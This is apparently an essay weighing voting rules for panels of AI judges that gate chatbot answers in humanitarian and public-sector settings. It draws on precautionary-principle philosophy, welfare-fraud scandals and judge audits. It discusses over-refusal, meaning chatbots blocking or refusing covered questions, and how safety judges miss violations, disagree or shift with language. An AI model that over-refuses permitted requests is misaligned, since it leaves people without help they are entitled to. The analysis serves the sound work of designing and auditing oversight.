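Someone could use the precautionary principle to argue for the any-flag rule as follows. We should take precautions against credible threats of serious harm, even when we are uncertain about them. A flag from one competent judge shows that there is such a threat. Blocking the answer is a suitable precaution, because at worst it inconveniences a user. The gate should therefore block every answer that receives a flag.

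Many flags don't concern serious harm. Persson (2016) argues in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?* that extra precaution is justified in several situations, including when the possible effects are severe, irreversible or irreplaceable, and when false negatives are worse than false positives. Instructions for making a poison can meet these conditions. The winter fuel answer probably doesn't, because its harm is reversible. Precaution may therefore support the any-flag rule for some categories of violation but not all.

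Boyer-Kassem (2017) explains in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* that most writers think the principle doesn't apply when precise quantitative predictions are possible. An operator who can estimate how often a lone flag is right should therefore use the expected-cost threshold. Precaution is more relevant to a release gate, or to a new kind of attack that has been seen too rarely for anyone to estimate its success rate.

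Whether one dissenting judge reveals a credible threat depends on the judge. The Commission says officials should consider the views of a minority of scientists, provided their credibility and reputation are recognised. It also cites a World Trade Organization ruling that disagreement among qualified scientists who have investigated the particular issue may indicate scientific uncertainty. An AI judge that reacts to the word "password" hasn't investigated anything in that sense. A dissent that identifies the missing condition in the winter fuel answer deserves much more weight, though considering a minority view doesn't require letting it decide the verdict.

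In the running example, an answer with one flag is slightly less likely to contain a violation than an answer that no judge has checked. If an answer with one flag counts as a credible threat, so does every unchecked answer. With other judges, a lone flag can be strong evidence, as in Afrasyab's small medical sample.

The last premise, that blocking is nearly harmless, is often false, for example when a block stops an agent from sending a needed ambulance. The Commission asks officials to consider less restrictive measures that give the same protection. A gate's operator could similarly correct an answer or refer it to a reviewer instead of blocking it.

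An operator can also apply the same caution twice. The Commission distinguishes the caution scientists use when assessing a risk from the precaution officials use when deciding what to do about it, and notes that combining several worst-case assumptions exaggerates the real risk. If an operator tells each judge to flag anything doubtful and then blocks every answer that any judge flags, the gate will be much stricter than either choice alone would make it.

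### Maximin and expected cost

Philosophers have tried to give the principle a firmer basis in decision theory. One candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin ignores how likely the outcomes are.

Suppose the government department must choose a voting rule for the three judges in the running example. It treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

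| Rule | Expected cost of 10,000 answers | Worst cost of one answer | Worst cost if we ignore violations with no flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 280 | 20 | 20 |
| Any-flag | 1,428 | 20 | 1 |
| Block everything | 9,900 | 1 | 1 |

Majority rule has the lowest expected cost. Maximin favours blocking everything, because a violation can get past all three judges even under the any-flag rule. For maximin to support the any-flag rule, the department would have to ignore that possibility, perhaps because only about 0.01% of unflagged answers contain a violation. The any-flag rule would then tie with blocking everything, and the department could prefer it because it blocks fewer safe answers.

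But the department needs a probability to decide which violations to ignore, and the same data show that a lone flag is right only 0.7% of the time. The department has little reason to use the first figure and disregard the second. The charity, with its ratio of 200, already prefers the any-flag rule on expected loss, so it doesn't need maximin.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends maximin only under conditions adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. The decision-maker must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing differently. The outcomes considered must also be realistic, so that a far-fetched disaster can't determine the choice.

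These conditions could hold when one judge warns that a new kind of prompt may be extracting instructions for a biological weapon. Nobody can yet estimate the danger, the outcome would be unacceptable, and a student whose question is blocked can consult a textbook. The conditions don't hold for the winter fuel answer, or for an agent that sends ambulances, where the people waiting for help have much to gain from a correct decision.

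Gardiner's defence is therefore plausible for a gate but covers few of the gate's decisions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even the claim that Gardiner's version matches our intuitions about the main environmental cases. It argues that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation does better, and that these practices can't be ranked from weak to strong.

A less extreme approach gives bad outcomes extra weight without considering only the worst one. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk-avoidance is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities, and it can apply even when the probabilities are known. In the running example, the department would have to treat the 0.7% chance of a violation as if it were about 5%, seven times as large, to justify blocking answers with only one flag. Some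 people may be that cautious, but they should recognise how much extra weight they are giving to a missed violation.

### When every option carries a risk

In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) argues that the strongest forms of the principle are incoherent. Regulating can create risks, and so can not regulating. A principle that forbids any step with a risk of harm therefore forbids every option, including the precaution itself. People may not notice this because they think about one risk and overlook the others.

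A chatbot's operator can face this problem when a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. An answer might help a poisoner, but blocking it could delay treatment if the user is a parent whose child has just swallowed something. If any possibility of death is enough to rule out an option, the operator can neither answer nor refuse.

Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a usable version of the principle has to specify how much evidence of harm it requires, how serious the harm must be and what precaution it recommends. One version he considers would restrict an activity if it could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. With conditions like these, a minor or far-fetched risk from the precaution itself no longer rules it out.

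Steel also requires the precaution to be proportionate, which involves two tests. Consistency means that the version of the principle being used must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

For the question about chemicals, a complete refusal might also lead to a death, so it could fail the consistency test if the operator counts one death as a catastrophe. The chatbot could instead warn against dangerous combinations, leave out instructions for producing a toxic gas and give a poison helpline number. This would probably pass, and it burdens users less than a refusal.

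Steel's reply seems to me to answer Sunstein's general objection, but it also weakens the case for the any-flag rule. An operator can't know whether a refusal is consistent without comparing the possible harms of answering and refusing, and one judge's flag doesn't provide that comparison. The conditions also leave room for judgement, since operators could disagree about what counts as a catastrophe or a plausible mechanism.

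### Peterson's impossibility theorems

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, the philosopher Martin Peterson (2006) shows mathematically that several versions of the principle contradict other requirements that seem reasonable for any decision rule. His argument applies to the principle as a rule for choosing between actions, and does not rule out using it to guide beliefs.

To illustrate the first theorem, suppose two gates are equally likely to release instructions for a deadly poison, but the second blocks fewer harmless questions. The second gate is obviously better, but under one version of the principle they are equally good because they have the same chance of a fatal outcome. A defender of precaution can avoid this problem by using less serious drawbacks, such as blocking harmless questions, to choose between options with the same risk of catastrophe.

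The second theorem concerns a weaker version of the principle, which doesn't treat such options as equally good. If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, this version favours the safer one, provided that the other is sufficiently more likely to be fatal and the chances aren't negligible. Peterson assumes that an improvement in ordinary outcomes can compensate for some increase in the risk of a fatal one. He also assumes that preferences are complete and consistent, and that nobody prefers an option that does no better in any circumstances. Combining these assumptions with the weaker version leads to a contradiction.

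Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but rejects some of its premises. He objects that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, while the principle may be most useful when we can't make one. CFCs, for example, damaged the ozone layer in a way people had not anticipated. He also argues that anyone who accepts the principle would reject the premise that ordinary benefits can compensate for a greater risk of catastrophe.

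His other objection is that Peterson's version considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines a team repairing a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose one plan has a 3% chance of killing the team in a single kind of accident, while another has a 1% chance of killing them in each of ten mutually exclusive kinds. No sensible supporter of precaution would choose the second plan, since its total risk is 10%, but Peterson's version could favour it by comparing only 3% with 1%.

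Peterson defended the argument in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) has since proved more general versions of the theorems that don't require us to compare the likelihood of every event or the value of every outcome. In the second of these, each option has only one catastrophic outcome, so the problem with the repair team doesn't arise. The contradiction appears if, in even one pair of options, the riskier is acceptable despite being sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe.

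A supporter of precaution can avoid the contradiction by refusing every such trade. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, likewise finds it difficult to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. But an operator who chooses to keep running a chatbot with a non-negligible chance of contributing to a catastrophe has already accepted such a trade. That operator can't consistently claim that no benefit to users could justify more risk.

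Stewart suggests weighing costs and benefits first and applying caution second. If the probabilities are uncertain, the decision-maker uses a range of reasonable estimates and keeps every option that is best under at least one of them. The decision-maker can then use a more cautious rule to choose among the remaining options.

Suppose an operator has checked only a small sample of answers with one flag, and thinks that between 0.3% and 2% contain violations. The break-even ratio, above which the any-flag rule is worthwhile, is then between 49 and about 330. The charity's ratio of 200 falls within that range, so either rule could be better, and caution can justify choosing the any-flag rule. The department's ratio of 20 is below the whole range, so it should choose majority rule even if it is cautious.

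In *The precautionary principle*, Katie Steele argues that the principle is best understood as guidance for setting up a decision, rather than as a new way of making one. On her reading, a decision-maker should compare the feasible alternatives and all their possible outcomes, including uncertain ones. For a split verdict, this means considering a referral or a corrected answer as well as passing or blocking the original, but the principle doesn't determine which option the operator should choose.

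### How often are precautions unnecessary?

Hansen and Tickner tested the common criticism that precaution leads to many needless regulations. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, they collected 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation or false alarms in health and environmental policy, and concluded that only four were genuine.

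| Hansen and Tickner's classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| There was a real risk | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", at least 67%, that the risk was not real. Hansen and Tickner looked first for reviews by international bodies, then national reviews, then individual studies.

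One of the four was the 1977 US decision to require a warning label on saccharin, which had caused bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that later appeared irrelevant to humans. Another was American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation. The third was in 1971, when the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a plant disease returned, but the disease did much less damage than the year before. The fourth was the 1976 mass vaccination against swine flu.

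Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, and that fear of them shouldn't prevent justified precautions. Their review is good evidence that critics have exaggerated many individual cases. It is much weaker evidence about how often precautions are unnecessary. The 88 cases came from critics' complaints rather than from a sample of regulations, so four out of 88 is not a false-alarm rate. The case studies in the agency's earlier volume can't show which error is more common either, since all of them were false negatives.

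The criteria also make it hard for a case to count as a false alarm. Scientists can rarely establish that something is harmless, and Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Of the 32 cases they classified as either a real risk or a genuine false alarm, four were false alarms, or one in eight. If all 32 unsettled cases also turned out to be needless regulations, the share would rise to 36 out of 64. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on the unsettled cases.

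Some harmful false alarms don't count because no regulator acted on them. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism reduced vaccinations in the UK, but health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of regulation, but a study of all the harm done by false alarms would have to include them. It would also have to include the cases that concern Sunstein, where a precaution created another risk.

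Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They also suggest that false positives may be rare because regulators already try hard to avoid them. If so, the low number is weak evidence of what would happen under a stricter policy. A gate that uses majority rule will also raise few false alarms, but we can't tell from its record how many more the any-flag rule would raise.

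The swine flu case shows why a false alarm isn't always a bad decision. A new strain had infected soldiers at an army base, and experts feared a pandemic. The vaccination programme was expected to cost $135 million, while the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If those figures are right and vaccination would have prevented the whole loss, the programme was worth its expected price if the chance of a pandemic like 1957's was above about 2%, or the chance of one like 1968's was above about 3.5%.

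No pandemic came. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December 1976, officials had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The government later paid $83 million in compensation.

Before the programme began, one member of the government's vaccine advisory committee suggested producing the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. Some officials considered it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. They may have been right, but Hansen and Tickner conclude that decision-makers should discuss dissenting views openly before they act. The any-flag rule protects dissenters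 only when they want more caution, so it would not have protected this member, who wanted less immediate action and whose alternative deserved a proper hearing.

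## Which error harms people in humanitarian and public-sector AI?

In aid and welfare work, the cautious choice depends on what a gate checks. A gate on outputs checks what an AI system tells people, and if it misses a violation, a refugee may act on dangerous advice. A gate on people checks who may receive food or benefits, and it flags anyone who appears ineligible or dishonest. If it misses a real case, the agency loses some money, but a false alarm may take away the money a family lives on.

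Suppose the three independent judges of the running example screen 10,000 families, of whom 100 have made improper claims, and a flagged family's payments stop. The any-flag rule cuts off about 1,412 eligible families, majority rule about 72 and unanimity about one. As before, majority rule is better than unanimity only if a miss is at least about twice as bad as a false alarm. Few aid agencies would say that paying an improper claim is twice as bad as cutting off an eligible family. If a flag only prompts a phone call to the family, each false alarm does far less harm, and a rule that flags more families can make sense.

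An output gate can also affect who gets help. If a chatbot wrongly tells an eligible family that they can't apply, the output gate has missed a violation, but the family is no better off than if a gate that screens people had wrongly flagged them.

### What the sector's own documents ask for

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted an AI policy in 2024, and Pierrick Devidal, one of its senior advisers, describes the policy's precautionary approach in a blog post. Staff should weigh the risks in each situation, use AI only where it makes a tangible difference to people's lives or to the ICRC's ability to help them, and avoid using it if effective safeguards aren't available. This approach mainly concerns whether to use AI at all, so it applies more directly to a release gate than to screening a single answer.

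Two of the policy's other requirements matter more once a system is running. People need a way to complain and obtain a remedy, and those who can't or don't want to use AI need an effective alternative. In the ICRC speech *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI*, Staehelin (2025) adds that humans must keep control of decisions affecting people's lives, rights and dignity. Staehelin also warns that biased data could hinder some groups' access to aid, so the ICRC's concern extends beyond dangerous outputs.

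*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the British government, sorts uses of AI into three risk tiers. The highest covers systems that directly affect people's access to assistance, protection or information. An organisation that is unsure which tier applies should choose the higher one. Unless an error would do little harm, a human expert should treat the AI's output as a recommendation, so a flag on a family shouldn't automatically stop its aid. The family should also know that AI influenced the decision and be able to contest it.

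The companion volume, *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), lists four red lines, any one of which stops a project if the organisation can't prevent the problem. They concern risks to people's safety, dangerous misinformation at scale, reliance on suppliers that compromises the organisation's independence, and the exclusion of particular groups in ways that nobody can detect and correct. This resembles an any-flag rule, with questions instead of judges. But an operator who blocks more answers to prevent misinformation may exclude people from information they need, so the red lines don't always support a stricter output gate.

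For chatbots in the highest tier, McElhinney and colleagues recommend using generated answers only for low-risk topics such as office hours. The chatbot should answer more sensitive questions with fixed text that an expert has checked, and on high-risk topics such as mental health it should refuse and offer a non-AI alternative. Organisations should also track recall and precision, compare results across groups, and temporarily have people review all outputs if performance falls below an agreed level.

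*State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (Lewis and Wiheba, 2026), a Harvard Law School paper addressed to governments, gives a hypothetical example in which officials use facial recognition to check whether someone collecting aid has registered for it. The software reports a match, a non-match or an uncertain result, and an official reviews it. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, forbids discriminatory exclusion from relief. Lewis and Wiheba argue that the official may need to recognise when a non-match or an uncertain result should not lead to exclusion, and must take responsibility for the decision. They also warn that the software may make more errors for some groups than for others, and that the register may be incomplete.

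The harm also depends on whether the errors fall on the same people each time. Suppose the software fails to recognise 1% of eligible people at each monthly distribution. If the failures are random, it turns away about 11% of eligible people at least once a year, and hardly anyone more than twice. If it always fails on the same people, perhaps because their registration photographs are poor, 1% of eligible people get nothing all year.

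None of this guidance explains how many flags should decide a split verdict. Devidal's account of the ICRC policy doesn't address this, and the policy's Persian edition, ICRC's *ایجاد رویکردی بشردوستانه و مسئولانه* (2025), acknowledges that the document probably can't answer every question that will arise. SAFE AI's guidance on risk and oversight assigns decisions to experts and a named senior person but has no rule for combining conflicting verdicts. Lewis and Wiheba come closest, because they have an official review uncertain results, but they consider one piece of software rather than a panel. Under all of this guidance, a person should be responsible, but an operator still has to decide which split verdicts that person sees and what happens to the user or the family in the meantime.

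### When a flag cost people their income

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and reclaimed it if they turned out not to qualify. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, its report on how the tax authority had treated parents it suspected of fraud. The tax authority identified some of these parents with a computer model that scored applications for risk so that staff could review the riskiest. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of Dutch citizenship as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency.

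The authority could stop payments to a family under suspicion and demand proof of the family's childcare costs. It read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who had failed to pay or document part of their own contribution could have to repay the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused an ordinary payment plan to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence.

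Parents could object and then go to court, but this gave them little protection. The committee criticised the administrative courts as well as the government, because judges had upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, abandoned it only in October 2019. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021.

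Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic to look for welfare overpayments. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared it with the income the person had reported each fortnight, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaged over the year, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

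Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated such a mismatch themselves, for example by asking the employer. Under the scheme, the person had to explain it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't respond or couldn't find the evidence, the agency could treat the average as their real income and demand repayment.

People could ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal. From 2017, some tribunal members ruled that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal those rulings but kept using the method, and most people who received a demand never learned of the rulings. In its 2021 judgment on a class action, the Federal Court recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, and had collected A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million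 in compensation. A 2025 settlement added A$475 million. The Royal Commission heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

A different voting rule would not have fixed Robodebt, because every judge would have seen the same average and the same apparent debt. Even a unanimous verdict would have been wrong. In the Dutch case, more careful flagging might have spared some families, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined others over small errors. The main protection in both cases would have been to put the burden of proof on the agency before it took or withheld any money, as some versions of the precautionary principle would require.

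Both schemes screened people, and neither used a panel of AI judges, so they don't show that a gate on AI outputs should be lenient.

### Testing judges on asylum questions

In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study for Mozilla.ai, Pakzad and Nissani tested output judges on chatbot answers to questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask. They prepared 30 scenarios in English and the same 30 in Farsi, on subjects such as sanctions, border checks and legal aid. Three chatbots answered all 60, and three automatic judges checked the 180 answers against a policy written for asylum work, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi. One of the researchers, who speaks Farsi and has experience of migration, rated the same answers for comparison.

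FlowJudge was more lenient than the researcher for every chatbot in both languages, by an average of about 0.4 to 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Glider was stricter than the researcher, by about 0.5 to 1.8 points, also on a five-point scale. If both judges sat on a panel of three, Glider's flags would often decide the result under the any-flag rule. Under majority rule, the third judge would often decide, since FlowJudge would rarely support a flag.

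That remaining judge, GPT-5-nano, passed or failed each answer. With the English policy, it failed 29 of the 180 answers, while the researcher failed 7. At least 23 of the 29 flags were false alarms by the researcher's labels. For example, the judge failed 11 of the English answers from one chatbot, Mistral Small, and the researcher failed none of them. But under the researcher's labels, an answer could pass with up to three violations, so a stricter person might have agreed with some of those flags.

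One flagged answer concerned a person in Croatia whom the authorities had told to unlock their phone. The judge treated the advice on buying another phone and creating new accounts as a way to evade the police, although the user had raised both ideas in the question. Pakzad and Nissani found that this judge sometimes had trouble distinguishing the user's words from the chatbot's, especially in Farsi.

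Translating the policy also changed the verdicts, although its meaning stayed the same. Glider's score moved by at least two points on 78 of the 180 answers. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict on about 15% of them, averaged over three runs. FlowJudge's score moved by at least two points on only three answers, but Pakzad and Nissani suspect it was consistent because it gave almost everything a high score.

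The most serious misses may be ones that every judge shares. Advice to contact the embassy is harmless for most travellers, but it could expose a political refugee to arrest or persecution, and a general safety policy wouldn't forbid it. In another scenario, an Iranian in Milan asked how long they had to appeal a rejected asylum claim. The chatbots gave deadlines of around 15 and 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers were inconsistent. None of the judges could look up the law, yet FlowJudge rated an answer "fully compliant" and factual. A stricter voting rule can't reliably catch such an error, so the operator needs a lawyer or a judge that can look up current law.

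The study has only one human rater, and Pakzad and Nissani ran two of the three judges just once. The published averages also don't show which judges flagged the same answers, so we can't use them to work out how well any voting rule would have performed.

### An audit of an institutional chatbot

The UN's computing centre and EPFL, a Swiss university, audited a chatbot that answers questions from World Bank documents before its public release. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compares the chatbot, which uses the Swiss model Apertus, with an otherwise identical system using GPT-5. EPFL (2026) says other public bodies can adapt the method.

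The chatbot is supposed to decline questions its documents can't answer. Answering one is a miss, and refusing a question the documents do cover is a false alarm.

| | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered 496 borderline questions it should have declined | 77% | 28% |
| Answered 200 off-topic questions it should have declined | 65% | 14% |
| Refused 189 questions about a single fact | 4.5% | 4.8% |
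| Refused 136 questions, most of which combined several facts | 1.1% | 0.4% |

GPT-5 had many fewer misses, with about the same rate of false alarms. The operator could therefore gain more by improving the model or its search for relevant documents than by choosing a stricter voting rule. Dandapani and colleagues recommend checking whether the retrieved documents support an answer, and warn against refusing more often in general.

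The wrong answers were often plausible. When asked about a project that the documents didn't cover, Apertus described a different one and cited a real file. Both systems also tended to accept false assumptions in a question. Across 110 questions that contained a neutrally worded false claim, Apertus corrected the claim in 7% of cases and GPT-5 in 18%. A person who wrongly believes they have 30 days left to appeal could ask how to use that time and get advice that doesn't correct the deadline.

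The audit also shows how much a score can depend on the way split verdicts are combined. Two AI judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked Apertus's answers to the 136 questions in the table's last row. GPT-4o accepted 51.5% as correct and Claude 65.4%. Dandapani and colleagues report the average, 58.5%. We can work out from the judges' published rate of agreement that they disagreed on about 30% of the answers. About 43% of the answers count as correct if one objection is enough to reject an answer, and about 74% if one approval is enough to accept it.

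Neither judge was a reliable substitute for a person. On a selected sample of 90 answers, GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator about correctness 54% of the time and Claude 59%. They agreed with the annotator about refusals 66% and 63% of the time, so the false-refusal rates in the table are uncertain too.

Missing verdicts had an even larger effect on a test with 320 harmful requests. The standard judge flagged 7 of Apertus's responses, or 2.2%, but nearly half of the responses were counted as passes because they were too long for it to process. A second judge, which could read all 320, flagged 41, or 12.8%, including 31 that the standard judge could not process. A person who checked 46 responses disagreed with four of the second judge's flags and found no violations it had missed.

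The audit used mostly English material about development finance, where a typical error was to attribute one country's grant to another. The error rates it found may not apply to a chatbot that advises refugees in several languages.

### When a blocked answer leaves someone with nothing

Suppose a mother in a refugee camp asks a chatbot whether her child's insulin is safe to use after three days without a fridge. Its draft answer is that insulin keeps for about four weeks at room temperature. That is broadly true below about 30°C, but a tent can get much hotter, and the answer doesn't mention heat. Two judges pass the answer and one flags the omission.

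Under majority rule, the system sends the answer whether or not anyone is available to help, while under the any-flag rule it blocks the answer. To compare the two, suppose there is a 20% chance that the heat has weakened the insulin. If it has, relying on the answer does 50 units of harm. If the mother gets no answer, the harm averages 30 units whether or not the insulin is weakened, because she may stop giving it to her child. These figures are invented, and only their relative size matters.

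| Decision | Harm if the insulin is good | Harm if heat has weakened it | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule: send the answer | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Any-flag rule, with no other help | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Any-flag rule, and a nurse replies the next day | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Any-flag rule, and the chatbot sends text that a nurse has checked | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Any-flag rule, and a nurse replies within an hour | 1 | 1 | 1 |

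The any-flag rule does the least harm when a nurse can reply quickly and the most when nobody can. With the same judges and the same answer, blocking is worthwhile only if the chance that the answer would mislead the woman asking is above 2% when a nurse replies within an hour, 30% when a nurse replies the next day, and 60% (30/50) when no other help is available.

The thresholds are this high because a miss counts only for the harm that a flag would have prevented. When a flag blocks the chatbot's bad advice, a mother whose insulin has weakened still needs help.

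The 20% is also much higher than the 0.7% chance of a violation after a lone flag in the running example. The higher figure is plausible here because the judge has identified a specific condition that the answer leaves out. At 0.7%, sending the answer would be better even if a nurse were available within the hour.

Checked text is a good compromise if there aren't enough nurses. It could tell the mother not to stop the insulin without medical advice, explain that heat can weaken insulin, list the signs that it isn't working and say where to find a clinic. An evacuation route is harder to handle this way because the safe road may change within hours. The chatbot could instead give an emergency number and the time of the last confirmed update, if someone keeps both current.

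### How strict should the gate be?

People who use humanitarian chatbots often have more to lose from bad advice than most users do. McElhinney and colleagues point out that those most affected by such systems usually have the fewest ways to question or correct them. A refugee who misses an appeal deadline may face deportation before anyone at the charity learns of the mistake. This is a strong argument for a strict gate that stops advice about embassies, legal deadlines and border crossings if even one judge sees a problem.

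But the same people may have nowhere better to ask. Pakzad and Nissani observe that displaced people already take sensitive questions to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, including some they hesitate to ask a humanitarian chatbot. If a blocked user gets the same bad advice elsewhere, the block has prevented no harm. It may even cause harm if the general chatbot has less information about asylum law or the user stops trusting the charity.

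A strict gate may also treat languages unequally. With the English policy, Glider scored GPT-4o's Farsi answers 0.9 points below its English ones on average, while the researcher saw a difference of only about 0.1. A gate that relied on Glider would probably block too many of those Farsi answers. FlowJudge had the opposite bias, scoring the Farsi answers 0.4 points above the English ones although the researcher thought them slightly worse. Farsi speakers could therefore face more false alarms from a strict judge and more misses from a lenient one, and the any-flag rule would correct only the misses.

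For outputs, I think the any-flag rule is reasonable on grave subjects if the user is quickly given a person to talk to or checked text, in their own language. Without that, an operator should block an answer only when the evidence against it is strong, and consider keeping the chatbot off the subject, with a clear notice of where to get help. If caseworkers answer Farsi questions only on weekdays, the gate may need different rules at the weekend.

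When an AI system screens people for aid, a flag should start an inquiry, and the family should keep its aid until someone has heard its side. An aid agency may sometimes have to act faster, for example if a criminal group is collecting rations under hundreds of false names. Even then, it can give a disputed household a smaller emergency ration while it checks. This costs little if the claim is false and may keep the family fed if it is genuine.

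## How can an operator choose a rule and find what it misses?

An operator should first decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, or set a maximum miss rate if nobody can agree on that, so that it isn't tempted to choose a figure that justifies a favourite rule. It then has to find out how often each voting rule makes each error on its own traffic. To do this, it has people label a sample of answers, records every judge's vote on each one, compares the candidate rules on those votes and tests the best rule on fresh answers. The hardest part is getting the right sample, because it needs to include violations that no judge has flagged.

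### Comparing rules on the same votes

If the operator stores every vote, it can see how the judges' mistakes overlap and work out what any rule would have decided, without running the judges again. Suppose three judges of unequal quality review 10,000 answers, and people label every answer that at least one of them flagged. These figures are invented:

| Who flagged the answer | Violations | Safe answers | Safe answers per violation |
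|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three judges | 70 | 80 | 1.1 |
| Only judge A | 12 | 188 | 16 |
| Only judge B | 4 | 596 | 149 |
| Only judge C | 1 | 499 | 499 |

The last column is the break-even ratio for blocking each group. The government department, with a ratio of 20, should block answers flagged by two judges or by A alone. The charity, with a ratio of 200, should also block those flagged by B alone. Neither should use the any-flag rule, because C's lone flags are almost always wrong. Had they only counted flags, they would have treated all lone flags alike. Together, lone flags have a break-even ratio of about 75, so the charity would have blocked all of those answers and the department would have passed them all.

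Some of these counts are too small to rely on. If B's lone flags had included two violations instead of four, their break-even ratio would have been 299, and the charity should have passed them. Luck also affects the comparison between rules. Three judges allow 18 rules in which an extra flag never turns a block into a pass, not counting the two that pass or block everything. Whichever of the 18 does best on one sample will probably do a little worse on the next.

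The choice should also be confirmed on fresh data because new material may differ from the old. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents on replies from two models. For each model, the chosen threshold raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies. When the request templates and source formats changed, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. A random half of the original sample would not have revealed this problem, so the fresh data should come from a later period and include new kinds of request.

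### Misses that nobody checks

An operator can choose among these rules by labelling only the flagged answers, since every answer that any of the rules would block has at least one flag. But those labels can't show how many violations every judge missed. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in the men below it.

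Leaving out the unchecked cases makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, as *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 112 studies in major medical journals found this mistake in 54% of them.

Suppose the majority-rule gate from the earlier example, where all three judges shared a blind spot, has now handled 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 contain a violation. It flags 869 violations and 718 safe answers, and passes the other 131 violations. If reviewers check only the flagged answers, they find 869 violations and no misses, so recall appears to be 100%. The false-alarm rate also appears to be 100%, because the gate flagged every safe answer they checked.

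Now suppose they also check 2,000 answers drawn at random from the 98,413 that the gate passed, and find three violations. The estimated number of misses is

3 / 2,000 × 98,413 ≈ 148,

which gives an estimated recall of 869 / (869 + 148), or about 85%. The true figure is 87%. The estimate is much better than 100%, but it depends on just three answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 97%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* draws the same lesson from simulations, finding that corrections work poorly when there are few false negatives.

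The audit has to be random, so complaints can't replace it. The operator can still sample some groups more heavily if it weights the results back to the whole population. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) did this when checking its AI judges. For each judge, people who hadn't seen its verdicts reviewed four flagged cases, three passed cases and three borderline ones. One judge had an estimated recall of 100%, but according to the study, ten cases can reveal only substantial errors.

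An audit that checks only answers with one flag, because the judges disagreed about them, would find none of the 101 violations that all three judges passed in the blind-spot example. A small pilot can help an operator decide where to look next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) checked 650 AI-labelled records and found 73 misses and 14 false positives. It estimated that misses caused 91% of the bias in its results, with an interval of 57% to 99%, so it directed the next round of checks at unflagged records.

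### What a test with no misses can show

Suppose a gate catches every one of n violations in a test. If its true miss rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

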